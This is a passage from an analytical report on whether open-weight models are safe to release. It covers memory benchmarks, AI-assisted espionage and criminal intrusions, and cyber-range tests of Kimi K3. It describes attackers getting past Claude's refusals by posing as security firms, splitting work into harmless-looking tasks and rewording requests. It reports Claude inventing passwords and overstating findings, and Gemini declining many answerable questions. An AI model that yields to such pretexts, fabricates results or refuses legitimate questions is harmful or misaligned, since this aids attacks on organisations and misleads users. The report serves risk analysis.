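| Llama 3.1 8B | Open weights | 78.7% | 23.8% | 21.0% |

Almost all the models could use the right memories when they had them. Their main trouble was building and searching the memory store. No model wrote down even a quarter of what human reviewers of the conversations thought it should. Kimi K3 still answered three-quarters of the questions, probably because many were about prominent facts it had written down. It also sometimes guessed right, since about 8% of its correct answers had no support in the memories it had selected.

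Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote down the most but still did badly, because it declined to answer 42% of the questions, even though they all had answers. Kimi K3 declined 9%. Each model gave wrong or unusable answers in roughly 16% of cases. Someone might prefer Kimi K3 if they can check the answers, and the more cautious Gemini otherwise.

Open-weight models got the two best scores when using memories they had made themselves, so this test shows no sign that closed models are better at keeping notes. The test is limited because its conversations are artificial, GPT-5-mini graded the answers, and remembering how a user likes to work is different from keeping track of a long technical operation. A score of 75% would also be poor for a human assistant. But without stored memories, Kimi K3 would have had no information from the earlier sessions.

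### GPT-6 Astra with two kinds of memory

Software can also change how well a model performs within a single long task. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting, and scores higher by using fewer actions. People can solve all the games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports tests of Astra in September 2026 with two harnesses, the software that connects the model to the games. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It invented a shorthand for them, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a plan to move parts of a puzzle. Its best score was 62.7%. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's own features to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the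 next and to compact the conversation when it grew long. Astra's best score with this harness was 99.9%.

These two headline scores also differ in how much reasoning the testers told Astra to do. The 62.7% comes from the "max" setting and the 99.9% from "high". ARC Prize ran both harnesses at every setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
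| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

At equal effort the gap is 36 points at "max" and 45 at "high", so the difference in settings doesn't explain it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* observed that Astra with OpenAI's features still beat its best Standard harness result by 34 points when reasoning effort was set to "none". The Provider Adapter runs also cost less, about $17,000 to $23,000 depending on the setting, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 on the Standard harness. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, they used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

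OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the likely reason in July, after an experiment with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness kept the model's past moves and brief notes but discarded its private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also cut the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cuts with summaries, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra are consistent with this result.

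The gap doesn't measure the value of memory alone. Both experiments changed two things at once, so the final scores can't separate the effect of keeping the reasoning from the effect of the summaries. OpenAI also trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so taking it away both removes information and puts the model in conditions it wasn't trained for. The games test memory during one task, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether anything carries over into a new session.

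Other software may do as well as OpenAI's. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that its open-source harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%. Strands Agents is promoting its own product, though, and the harness may have helped with more than memory. Additional software doesn't always help. ARC Prize (2026) describes a competition entry, built on a template for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, that had its best run with all the extra components turned off. Similarly, Khanal and colleagues found that a simple memory didn't help any of ten open models with long tasks.

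### Three million tokens in a one-million-token window

A hypothetical project shows how the substitutes work together. It runs for 60 sessions, each producing 50,000 tokens of records, for a total of three million. The model's context window holds one million. In the 61st session, the user wants a final report that depends on 20 facts spread evenly over the project.

If the software loads the latest 18 sessions in full, they take up 900,000 tokens and leave 100,000 for the new work. The loaded sessions contain 6 of the 20 facts. The other 14 are in the first 42 sessions, which don't fit.

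Suppose instead that the model wrote 500 tokens of notes after each session. All 60 sets of notes come to 30,000 tokens, which is 1% of the records and 3% of the window. How much they help depends on what the model chose to write down:

| What is in the window | Tokens carried over | Facts available, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing from earlier sessions | 0 | 0 of 20 |
| Latest 18 sessions in full | 900,000 | 6 |
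| Notes on all 60 sessions, keeping 20% of the facts | 30,000 | 4 |
| Notes on all 60 sessions, keeping 80% of the facts | 30,000 | 16 |
| Latest 18 sessions in full, and notes on the rest keeping 80% | 921,000 | about 17 |

A model with poor notes does worse than one with no notes and a long context window, but a model with good notes does much better and needs far less room. A fifth is close to the share that most of the models in DyadMem wrote down. Those models didn't know what questions would follow, though, whereas a user who knows the goal can tell the model what to record.

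Search can recover much of the rest. The full record takes up about as much disk space as a few photographs, so there is no need to delete it. A note can record that the supplier's prices are in session 7 instead of listing them, and the software can load that session when it's needed and unload it afterwards. The project fails only if the notes contain neither a needed fact nor any clue to where it is, and the search misses it too. The user can reduce that risk by reading 500 tokens of notes at the end of each day and adding whatever the model left out.

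### What this means for published weights

The first premise is true of memory in a strict sense, since a model with fixed weights keeps nothing from one session to the next. The second premise, that serious misuse requires the model itself to have the ability, is much weaker. A fraudster deceiving 40 people needs a record of what each victim has heard, but a spreadsheet can hold that record, and the model needs only to read the right row before it writes the next message. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers' software also stored the state of the operation between sessions.

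Users of closed models can also keep notes on their own computers, but those notes pass through the provider's machines whenever the model reads them. The provider therefore has a chance to notice, for example, a list of fraud victims and close the account. The provider also decides how long the context window is, whether earlier reasoning carries over, and whether customers may fine-tune the model.

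Someone who runs downloaded weights makes all those decisions alone. The model's reasoning is text on the user's own machine, and it stays there unless the user deletes it. Free memory software already exists. *Mnemon* (2026) cites several memory systems in public code repositories, one of them made for a DeepSeek harness. Nobody but the user can delete the notes, shorten the window or withdraw the software. A developer that tests a model without such software before publishing it will therefore underestimate what some users can do with the model.

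The main limits are practical. Long windows need a lot of expensive computer memory, especially with a model as large as Kimi K3, and the DyadMem scores suggest that an unsupervised system will regularly forget or confuse things. These limits protect best against projects that must run for weeks without a person checking them.

### Models that learn during use

Some researchers want models to keep learning after training, which they call continual learning. The blog post *Continual Learning* describes it as the missing piece of AGI.

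Hendrycks and colleagues suggest one way to do it, using a small add-on, a LoRA adapter, that would keep adjusting as the model gained experience. A model's weights are stored in large tables called matrices. An adapter leaves a matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the model calculates with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, then W contains about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together contain about 66,000, or 0.4% as many. After each day's session, the software could turn the records into training examples, adjust only A and B, and load them again the next morning.

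People can already train adapters, but systems lack a reliable way to decide for themselves what to learn, and to do so every day without losing older skills or making their mistakes permanent. A good solution would help with skills that are hard to write down, though it wouldn't replace a notes file for facts such as phone numbers. A person can read a colleague's notes on picking locks and still be slow until they practice. A model that learned from practice could similarly improve at a task over weeks in a way that notes wouldn't allow.

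It would also weaken the third premise, that what is missing at release stays missing. Each downloaded copy would change as it learned from its user, so the developer's tests would describe only the model as released. The provider of a closed model could inspect what a customer's copy had learned and reset it, but with an open-weight model the user would control the learning. A copy used for criminal work might also stop refusing harmful requests, since fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can already remove a model's training to refuse.

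## The 2025 espionage campaign: who supplied the plan and the memory

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using its closed model, Claude, to break into companies and government agencies. Claude did most of the hands-on work, but people chose the targets and decided when to go further. Software outside the model kept the records that let the work continue across sessions. The case therefore tests the second premise, that serious misuse requires the model itself to plan and remember.

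### Anthropic's account

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group the company calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them.

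The attackers built a scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. An operator entered a target, and the scaffold assigned several copies of Claude to separate jobs, such as surveying the target's network or sorting stolen data. Most of the other tools were standard open-source security programs. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, but the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and gave it small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

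Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people supplied 10 to 20% of the total effort. People had to approve the move from surveying a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords to get further in, and the choice of what data to take. In a shorter summary, Anthropic estimates that people made decisions at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" in each hacking campaign. In one example from the full report, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes on review. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the person for five to twenty minutes. Even if Claude took the shortest time and the person the longest, the person's share of the total time would be about 14% in both examples.

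If people do a fifth of the work, they can get through five times as much as they could alone, and if they do a tenth, ten times as much. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, similarly estimated in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the operation would have taken a team of about ten without AI. These figures don't seem to include building the scaffold, which people did themselves and which Klein called the hardest part.

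Claude also made things up and often overstated what it had found. It sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery. The attackers therefore had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Who did what

The report describes the work in enough detail to divide it up:

| Part of the work | Who did most of it | What the others added |
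| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing targets | People | The model picked out valuable systems inside each network |
| Overall plan | People | The scaffold moved the operation from phase to phase, and the model helped to split phases into tasks |
| Individual steps | Model | The scaffold connected it to the tools |
| Memory | Scaffold | The model wrote notes on what it had found and done |
| Checking | People | The model tested some of its own findings |

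Two of these entries need interpretation. Anthropic says in one passage that the scaffold maintained the state of the attack across sessions, and in another that Claude kept track of the operation for several days. Both can be true, because whatever Claude "remembered" on the third day must have come from text that the software had stored and given back to it. Claude wrote much of that text, in files that also let one human operator take over from another.

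The planning is harder to attribute to either Claude or the attackers. The full report says Claude split complex attacks into separate tasks, while the summary says the attackers did. Claude may therefore have done much of the planning at the level between the broad phases and the individual commands.

The second premise fails for memory. The model had no persistent memory of its own, but stored files were enough to keep an espionage operation going for days. The result for planning is less clear. The model must have had some ability to plan, because it worked for hours between reviews, choosing what to try next based on what it had just learned. But it didn't need to plan the whole operation, because people had laid out the phases in advance and reviewed the results before each major step. They also made up for its unreliable reasoning by checking its claims.

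A defender of the premise could reply that GTG-1002 had the resources and skill to supply all this. A novice with the same model might have had no scaffold and no idea which of the model's discoveries were real. The model's weaknesses would then still have protected potential victims from less capable attackers. This argument was reasonable in 2025, but it depends on good scaffolds remaining hard to obtain.

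### Doubts about the report

Many security researchers disliked the report, mostly because outsiders couldn't verify it. Companies that expose a hacking campaign usually publish indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses or file fingerprints that other organisations can look for on their own networks, but Anthropic published none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained about this and said that existing defences could detect the techniques described. An offensive security specialist known as djnn made the same complaint in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* and pointed out that the report didn't name the attackers' tools. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and other partners, and didn't want to make them public.

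That reply may satisfy the partners, but everyone else still has to rely on one company's account of its own product. Anthropic also had to correct its summary the day after publication, because it had said Claude made thousands of requests per second. The correct figure was thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second. On the other hand, Anthropic reported that Claude invented passwords, which it would have had little reason to do if it only wanted to advertise Claude.

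Other critics questioned how much the model had contributed. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but said outsiders didn't know which tasks AI had actually sped up, how often people had to step in, or what ordinary automated tools could have done instead. Klein himself told CyberScoop that the operation was not fully automatic. Each time Claude listed its findings, it had to wait for a person to review them before starting the next stage.

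If people did more than Anthropic thought, the attackers needed even less planning from the model, which further weakens the second premise of the case for safe release. But the model would also have added less to what the group could do without it, so the marginal risk would be smaller. Easterly's question about ordinary tools is the right one for measuring that risk, and Anthropic's report doesn't answer it.

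The attribution to China also puzzled people. The security researcher known as the Grugq asked why, if China was doing so well in AI, its hackers had to use Anthropic. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, said that a state group wanting to stay hidden would probably have built something in-house, and suggested that the attackers wanted to be caught, as a message to Washington. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese state groups, and targets that matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday, though this shows at most where they worked. Klein said that Anthropic had further evidence it couldn't disclose.

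A simpler explanation is that the attackers chose Claude because it was good at the job. The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 says that Chinese hackers want Western models but find their safeguards harder to get around, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. TeamT5 also reports that a group it calls Slime22 used Claude Code inside a Taiwanese technology company after posing as an engineer running a security test.

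LeCun dismissed the report on different grounds. Replying to a US senator who had raised the alarm about it, he accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to scare people so that regulators would end open-source models. That accusation is about Anthropic's motive and doesn't address how the work was divided in the attack. The attack involved a closed model, so it is at least as much evidence that keeping weights private doesn't prevent misuse as it is that releasing them is risky.

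### The observer that published weights remove

Anthropic discovered the operation because every request passed through its computers. The attackers' false story about security testing worked at first, but their sustained activity eventually led to their detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic closed their accounts as it found them, warned the affected organisations and contacted the authorities. These steps came too late to prevent some of the intrusions.

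If GTG-1002 had run a downloaded model on its own servers, no developer would have seen the requests or had an account to close. The group could also have fine-tuned the model to stop refusing, and then it wouldn't have needed to disguise its tasks. The victims might still have noticed an intruder on their networks, but each would have seen only its own part of an operation against about 30 organisations.

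A provider isn't always a good observer, however. In *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. OALABS, a security research group, reconstructed the attacks from files he left on a hacked computer. His instructions were often vague, and Claude supplied most of the technical knowledge he seemed to lack. In more than 1,000 sessions the two models objected ten times, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request and insisting he had permission.

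Uren thinks the same hacker could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a user's own hardware, but OALABS didn't test this. The closed models' refusals and monitoring didn't keep this amateur out of 14 companies, which is evidence against relying on closed models to stop amateurs. It is hard to tell a criminal from a professional tester by their requests, because both ask for the same things.

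Attackers can also use an open-weight model through the developer's own service, where the developer can observe them. In July 2026 Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a hacker in the Chinese city of Zhuhai who used DeepSeek this way. DeepSeek could in principle have watched the requests and closed the account, as Anthropic did. Unit 42 thinks the hacker settled on DeepSeek because it had few safety controls. OpenAI confirmed that its systems had refused requests from an account it links to the same campaign, and had then disabled the account.

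### Attacks with open-weight models

The Zhuhai hacker's case is one of the best documented. In a session from May 2026, the hacker sent DeepSeek one instruction through a messaging app, and investigators recovered no further orders. The model looked for vulnerable systems, dropped one kind of target after it rated its prospects as poor, researched alternatives and chose another. All of these autonomous attempts failed because the systems it found weren't set up the way the attacks required.

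The same hacker had more success working by hand. Unit 42 reports that these manual operations took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hacker Commands DeepSeek via Telegram to Launch Autonomous Attacks* (2026) points out that Unit 42 also says it could confirm only three successfully exploited targets in the whole operation, and doesn't reconcile the two statements. Whichever count is right, the operation is evidence that an open-weight model could choose its own next steps in May 2026, but not that the model made the hacker more successful.

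Later attacks did succeed. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) covers a second Unit 42 investigation, into 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September. The attackers gained access or took data at ten of them. They used open-weight models throughout. GLM 5.2 ran 13 of the operations, and versions of DeepSeek V4 ran the other 12. The records show access to more than a million members' details at a teachers' union in the United States. Other targets included semiconductor companies, defence organisations and human rights groups.

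The scaffold in these attacks was Cairn, a free program for testing computer security. It runs a loop in which the model reads a list of the facts established so far, chooses one action and carries it out. Cairn then adds the result to the list, which serves as the memory. People often supplied no more than a target and a one-line goal, and the operations then ran for 20 minutes to more than 50 hours. At one supplier, someone had gathered shared passwords beforehand and included them in the task.

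People did less of the planning than in the GTG-1002 campaign, and the model did more. Memory still came from the scaffold, which was now free. This weakens the argument that only a skilled team could make up for what a model lacks, though the attackers customised Cairn and may have been skilled themselves. Unit 42 thinks one person or a small team ran everything. It found that AI had increased the number of attacks but not their sophistication, since they mostly exploited weak passwords and well-known flaws.

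Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) reports that Amazon's investigators saw agents running on Cairn spend nearly a day failing to break into a university in East Asia. The agents then found a previously unreported flaw in medical imaging software and used it to get in. This shows persistence and a change of plan after repeated failure. The article doesn't identify the model the agents used, so the case can't count as confirmed misuse of open weights.

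Criminals have also used Cairn to make money. The security company Gambit found that one operator, using Cairn and two other free scaffolds, had compromised at least 27 companies and stolen more than 600,000 payment card records. Another company, NorForge, followed a campaign against more than 1,200 shopping sites. Báo Gia Lai's *Tin tặc dùng AI xâm nhập website*, a Vietnamese newspaper's summary of a Reuters report, gives NorForge's estimate that the AI cost about $5,000, or $50 for each successful intrusion. That implies about 100 successes, or roughly one site in 12. NorForge had no usage records, and its estimate leaves out the attackers' other expenses.

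### How strong the evidence is

Investigators have to establish two separate things, which model the attackers used and who the attackers were:

| Attacks | Model | What investigators had to go on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhuhai hacker | DeepSeek | Files and session logs that the hacker's agent had put online by mistake |
| 19 organisations | GLM 5.2, DeepSeek V4 | Records from the attackers' copy of Cairn |
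| Universities in East Asia | Not named | A Cairn control panel with no password |
| At least 27 companies | Not named | The attackers' own server |
| State-linked groups tracked by TeamT5 | DeepSeek, in one case only "likely" | Scripts and logs |

In the first two cases, the evidence for which model was used is strong, because the investigators had the attackers' own records. It is less certain who the attackers were. Unit 42 linked the Zhuhai hacker to a public account on a code-sharing site, but it has only moderate confidence that the attacks on the 19 organisations were Chinese intelligence gathering. It isn't publicly known whether those attackers ran the models on their own machines or paid a hosting service.

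The broadest claim comes from TeamT5, which said in August 2026 that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine work to AI. It had logs showing DeepSeek in use at several stages of an attack, but it couldn't always tell which model a group had used. It's also unclear how much of the increase AI caused, because the groups may have had more staff or new orders over the same period.

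Victims can rarely help identify the model, because a scan of a company's network looks much the same whether Claude, DeepSeek or a person ran it. The security firm Volexity had to infer that a group it was tracking in 2025 used a language model from indirect signs, including nonsensical decisions and the pace and variety of the group's campaigns. Volexity warned that no single sign was conclusive. Such evidence may show that a group used AI, but not whether the model's weights were open.

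A provider can count the misuse it catches. The reference site Malpedia tags Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 with 37 labels like GTG-1002. Nobody can compile such a list for models that people run privately, because nobody knows what share of attacks investigators discover or how often they can identify the model. If they discover one attack in ten and can identify the model in half of those, five recorded cases would mean about 100 actual ones. If they discover one in 100, the same five would mean about 1,000.

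The recorded cases are probably also unrepresentative. Most came to light because someone left a server or control panel open to the internet, so careful attackers are likely to be missing. Some attacks may be counted twice, since several companies have investigated people using Cairn. As of August 2026, TeamT5 had recorded no incident involving Kimi K3, then the most capable Chinese model, and thought that hackers found it too expensive to run. That is plausible for a model of its size, but K3 had been out for only a few weeks, and investigators might not have recognised an attack that used it.

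## Kimi K3: an open-weight model in long simulated attacks

In July 2026, British and American government evaluators reported that Kimi K3 had taken over a simulated company network without human help in one of ten attempts. The attack has 32 steps, so the result is evidence against the claim that open-weight models can't plan. But nobody was defending the network, and the best closed models succeeded far more often. The evaluators chose the model, recorded its commands and decided what help it got, so they didn't have to guess which model was used or how much a person did, as investigators of real attacks often do.

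### Narrow tasks and cyber ranges

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on narrow cyber tasks and on simulated networks. Each narrow task covers one skill, such as breaking a weak cipher or working out what a program does without its source code. Many are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI uses 70 narrow tasks to compare models over time. Eighteen suit someone with a technical job but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst, and eight usually require more than ten years' experience.

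A cyber range is a simulated network with many computers and weaknesses. The model has to carry out a chain of attacks in which each step depends on what it gained earlier. It might find a password early and need it hours later, and it has to detect when a route leads nowhere. Ranges therefore test planning and record-keeping much more than narrow tasks do.

One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It faces no defenders or security software, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI deliberately built a route through the network, so a model that gets stuck has missed an available way forward.

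Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

### How far open models trail on cyber tasks

In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models that had come out earlier:

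| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (similar) | 4 months |
| Narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (similar) | 5 months |
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 (similar) | just under 7 months |
| The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (better) | more than 7 months |

AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of 2025. This slightly understates the lag for DeepSeek, whose model did worse on the cyber range than a closed model seven months older. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence than results on the narrow tasks because it has fewer ranges. Even so, the lag on cyber tasks looks longer than the four-month average Epoch AI found across many kinds of test.

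A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in what models can do. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of narrow cyber tasks the leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the leaders can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as a model four months behind can, and about 2.8 times as long as a model seven months behind. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the trend, and AISI warns that its lag figures can't predict whether open models will make the same jump.

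In The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, and then stalled. AISI points out that a stall like this could mean either that the model lacks the technical skill for one particular step or that it can't keep a long operation going. Evaluators could find out which by completing the step for the model and seeing how far it gets afterwards.

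The cause matters for misuse because it determines which users could supply what the model lacks. A user who has the right technique can paste it into the context window, while a user who can't do the technical work but understands the operation could tell the model what to try next. If the model lacks both the technique and the ability to decide what to try next, a novice can do little to help it.

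Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models, favours an explanation closer to the second. In *Import AI 465*, he takes the wider gap on ranges as a sign that open models can look strong on the surface but cope less well with unfamiliar work. He also suspects that Moonshot tuned K3 to do well on popular tests. The stall at step 11 fits either explanation.

### The cost of an attempt

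The open models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt on a range would cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

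Someone could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 71 times for the price of one Opus attempt. The extra attempts help only if its failures are partly due to chance and nobody notices the failed attempts.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on the effects of keeping weights private, cautions against treating these figures as facts about criminals. AISI ran the open models through other companies, so its costs may have differed from the advertised ones. The time between two releases also doesn't measure how long a criminal group takes to switch models, which may depend on hardware, habit and whether the old model still meets its needs.

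### Kimi K3 in the British and American tests

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), first published their results on 23 July. They had reason to expect K3 to be well behind the leading models, because an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, had done much worse than GPT-5 when CAISI tested it in November 2025. K2 Thinking solved 40.0% of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and GPT-5 solved 73.5%.

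UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers The Last Ones and a test called ExploitBench. The exact ExploitBench scores in this table come from The Decoder:

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones, average step reached (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, full completions in 10 attempts | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |
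| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks with arbitrary code execution (of 41) | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |

K3 was therefore the best open-weight model the two institutes had tested on these measures, but it was still far behind the leading models. It averaged 17 steps, about the same as Opus 4.6, which was released five months earlier.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser, into a working attack. The model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from making the program crash to reading and changing memory that should be off limits. K3 never reached the last stage, arbitrary code execution, which allows an attacker to run any program on the victim's computer.

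K3 succeeded at none of the 41 tasks, but its true success rate on tasks like these could be as high as about 9%, the upper end of a 95% interval. Even so, the difference between 0 and 20 successes out of 41 is much too large to be luck, and it points to a real gap in technical skill. Many criminals wouldn't notice that gap. The attackers who used GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 against 19 organisations got in mostly through weak passwords and well-known flaws, which don't require developing a new browser attack.

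K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work. The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI policy, notes that K3 was therefore not compared with the versions customers normally get. A criminal may find that the closed models refuse work that K3, though less skilled, will attempt. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of K3's successor, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), but K3's weights were already public.

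### What one completion in ten shows

K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, which leaves its true success rate very uncertain. The usual exact method gives a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 45%. If the true rate were at the lower end, ten attempts would produce at least one success only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, they would produce no more than one success only 2.5% of the time. So K3 might finish the range almost half the time, or its one success might have been rare luck.

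The completed run still shows that K3, an open-weight model, can carry out a long attack by itself. The average number of steps is more useful for comparing models because it reflects all ten attempts. If the average of 17 includes the completed run of 32 steps, the other nine attempts averaged about 15.

We can estimate a model's chance of finishing the attack from the average number of steps it completes, if we assume that it gets each of the 32 steps right with the same probability s and stops at its first failure. It then completes s + s² + … + s³² steps on average and finishes with probability s³². An average of 17 steps gives s of about 0.96 and a chance of finishing of about 25%. An average of 28.5 gives s of about 0.993 and an 80% chance. The actual completion rates, one in ten for K3 and six or seven in ten for the best closed models, are somewhat lower, but with so few attempts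 they are compatible with these estimates.

The calculation is only a guide because the steps aren't equally hard. It shows how a small difference between the two kinds of model on a single step, 96% versus 99.3%, could become a large one over 32 steps. A person who corrected K3 after each failure would remove much of that difference.

Someone who doesn't want to supervise the model can run it repeatedly instead. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. If K3 costs as much to run as GLM-5.2, which is only a guess, each success would cost $460 on average. That is little money for a task that would take an expert about 20 hours, provided failed attempts alert nobody.

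### Keeping track of a long attack

The security company Irregular ran its own copy of K3. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes three sets of tests: self-contained technical tasks, multi-stage attacks, and searches for unknown flaws in real software. K3 solved several of the technical tasks, including one that involved breaking into more than one computer. It was best at turning partial access into a complete attack. It adapted publicly known techniques, wrote its own tools, worked out why they failed, and checked each stage before moving on.

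K3 was also the first open-weight model to complete one of the multi-stage attacks in CyScenarioBench. GLM-5.2 had often managed the early stages but never finished. To succeed, K3 had to keep track of passwords, several computers and its own failed attempts over a long session. Irregular found K3 substantially more reliable than earlier open models at this and at recovering when an approach didn't work. At the end of 2025, no publicly tested model, open or closed, had completed a CyScenarioBench attack.

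This is memory within a single job. K3's context window holds a million tokens, so the model could keep much of the record in context while it worked. Irregular doesn't explain what its scaffold stored or how it shortened a long history, so we can't tell how much of the record-keeping K3 did without help. But an attacker who downloads the weights would also use a scaffold.

In the third set of tests, K3 made progress on real software but never reached a confirmed attack. Irregular concludes that K3 trails the leading closed models less in basic security knowledge than in keeping an operation going, adapting to setbacks and turning partial progress into results. That matches the calculation above, in which a small difference at each step becomes a large one over 32 steps. But K3 was also far behind on ExploitBench, where turning a single flaw into a working browser attack is a concentrated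 technical problem, so it probably lacks some security knowledge as well as some ability to sustain an operation.

If Irregular is right about K3's main weakness, that weakness would do little to protect a victim from a skilled attacker, who can watch the operation and correct it, as the attackers using Claude did in the 2025 espionage campaign. It would be a greater obstacle for a novice, or for anyone who wants to attack hundreds of organisations without supervising each attack.

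### Easier with a list of flaws

A larger set of tests shows how much K3 depends on what it is told at the start. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RangeFactory*, tested four models on 1,148 simulated networks. In each, the model had to break into three computers in a row, and it could reach the second only from the first and the third only from the second. Every attempt was limited to an hour. The researchers varied how much information the model received:

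| Model | Access | Entry address and goal only | With a network map as well | With the target services, known flaws and required passwords too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | Open weights | 15.4% | 20.1% | 55.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open weights | 10.8% | 14.9% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open weights | 8.1% | 11.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | 4.5% | 6.6% | 23.5% |

The figures are the share of attempts that reached the third computer. K3 succeeded more than three times as often with full information as with only an address and a goal. Much of the difficulty is therefore finding out what is on the network and which weaknesses it has. The flaws were all public, so K3's training data may have included some of them, and naming them may have helped it recall that information.

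This result directly measures how much outside help can do, which bears on the second premise, that serious misuse requires the model itself to have the abilities. An attacker with good information about a victim can more than triple K3's chances of success without improving the model. The help in the test was generous, since real attackers seldom start with every password they need, though an attacker who has bought stolen passwords may have some of them.

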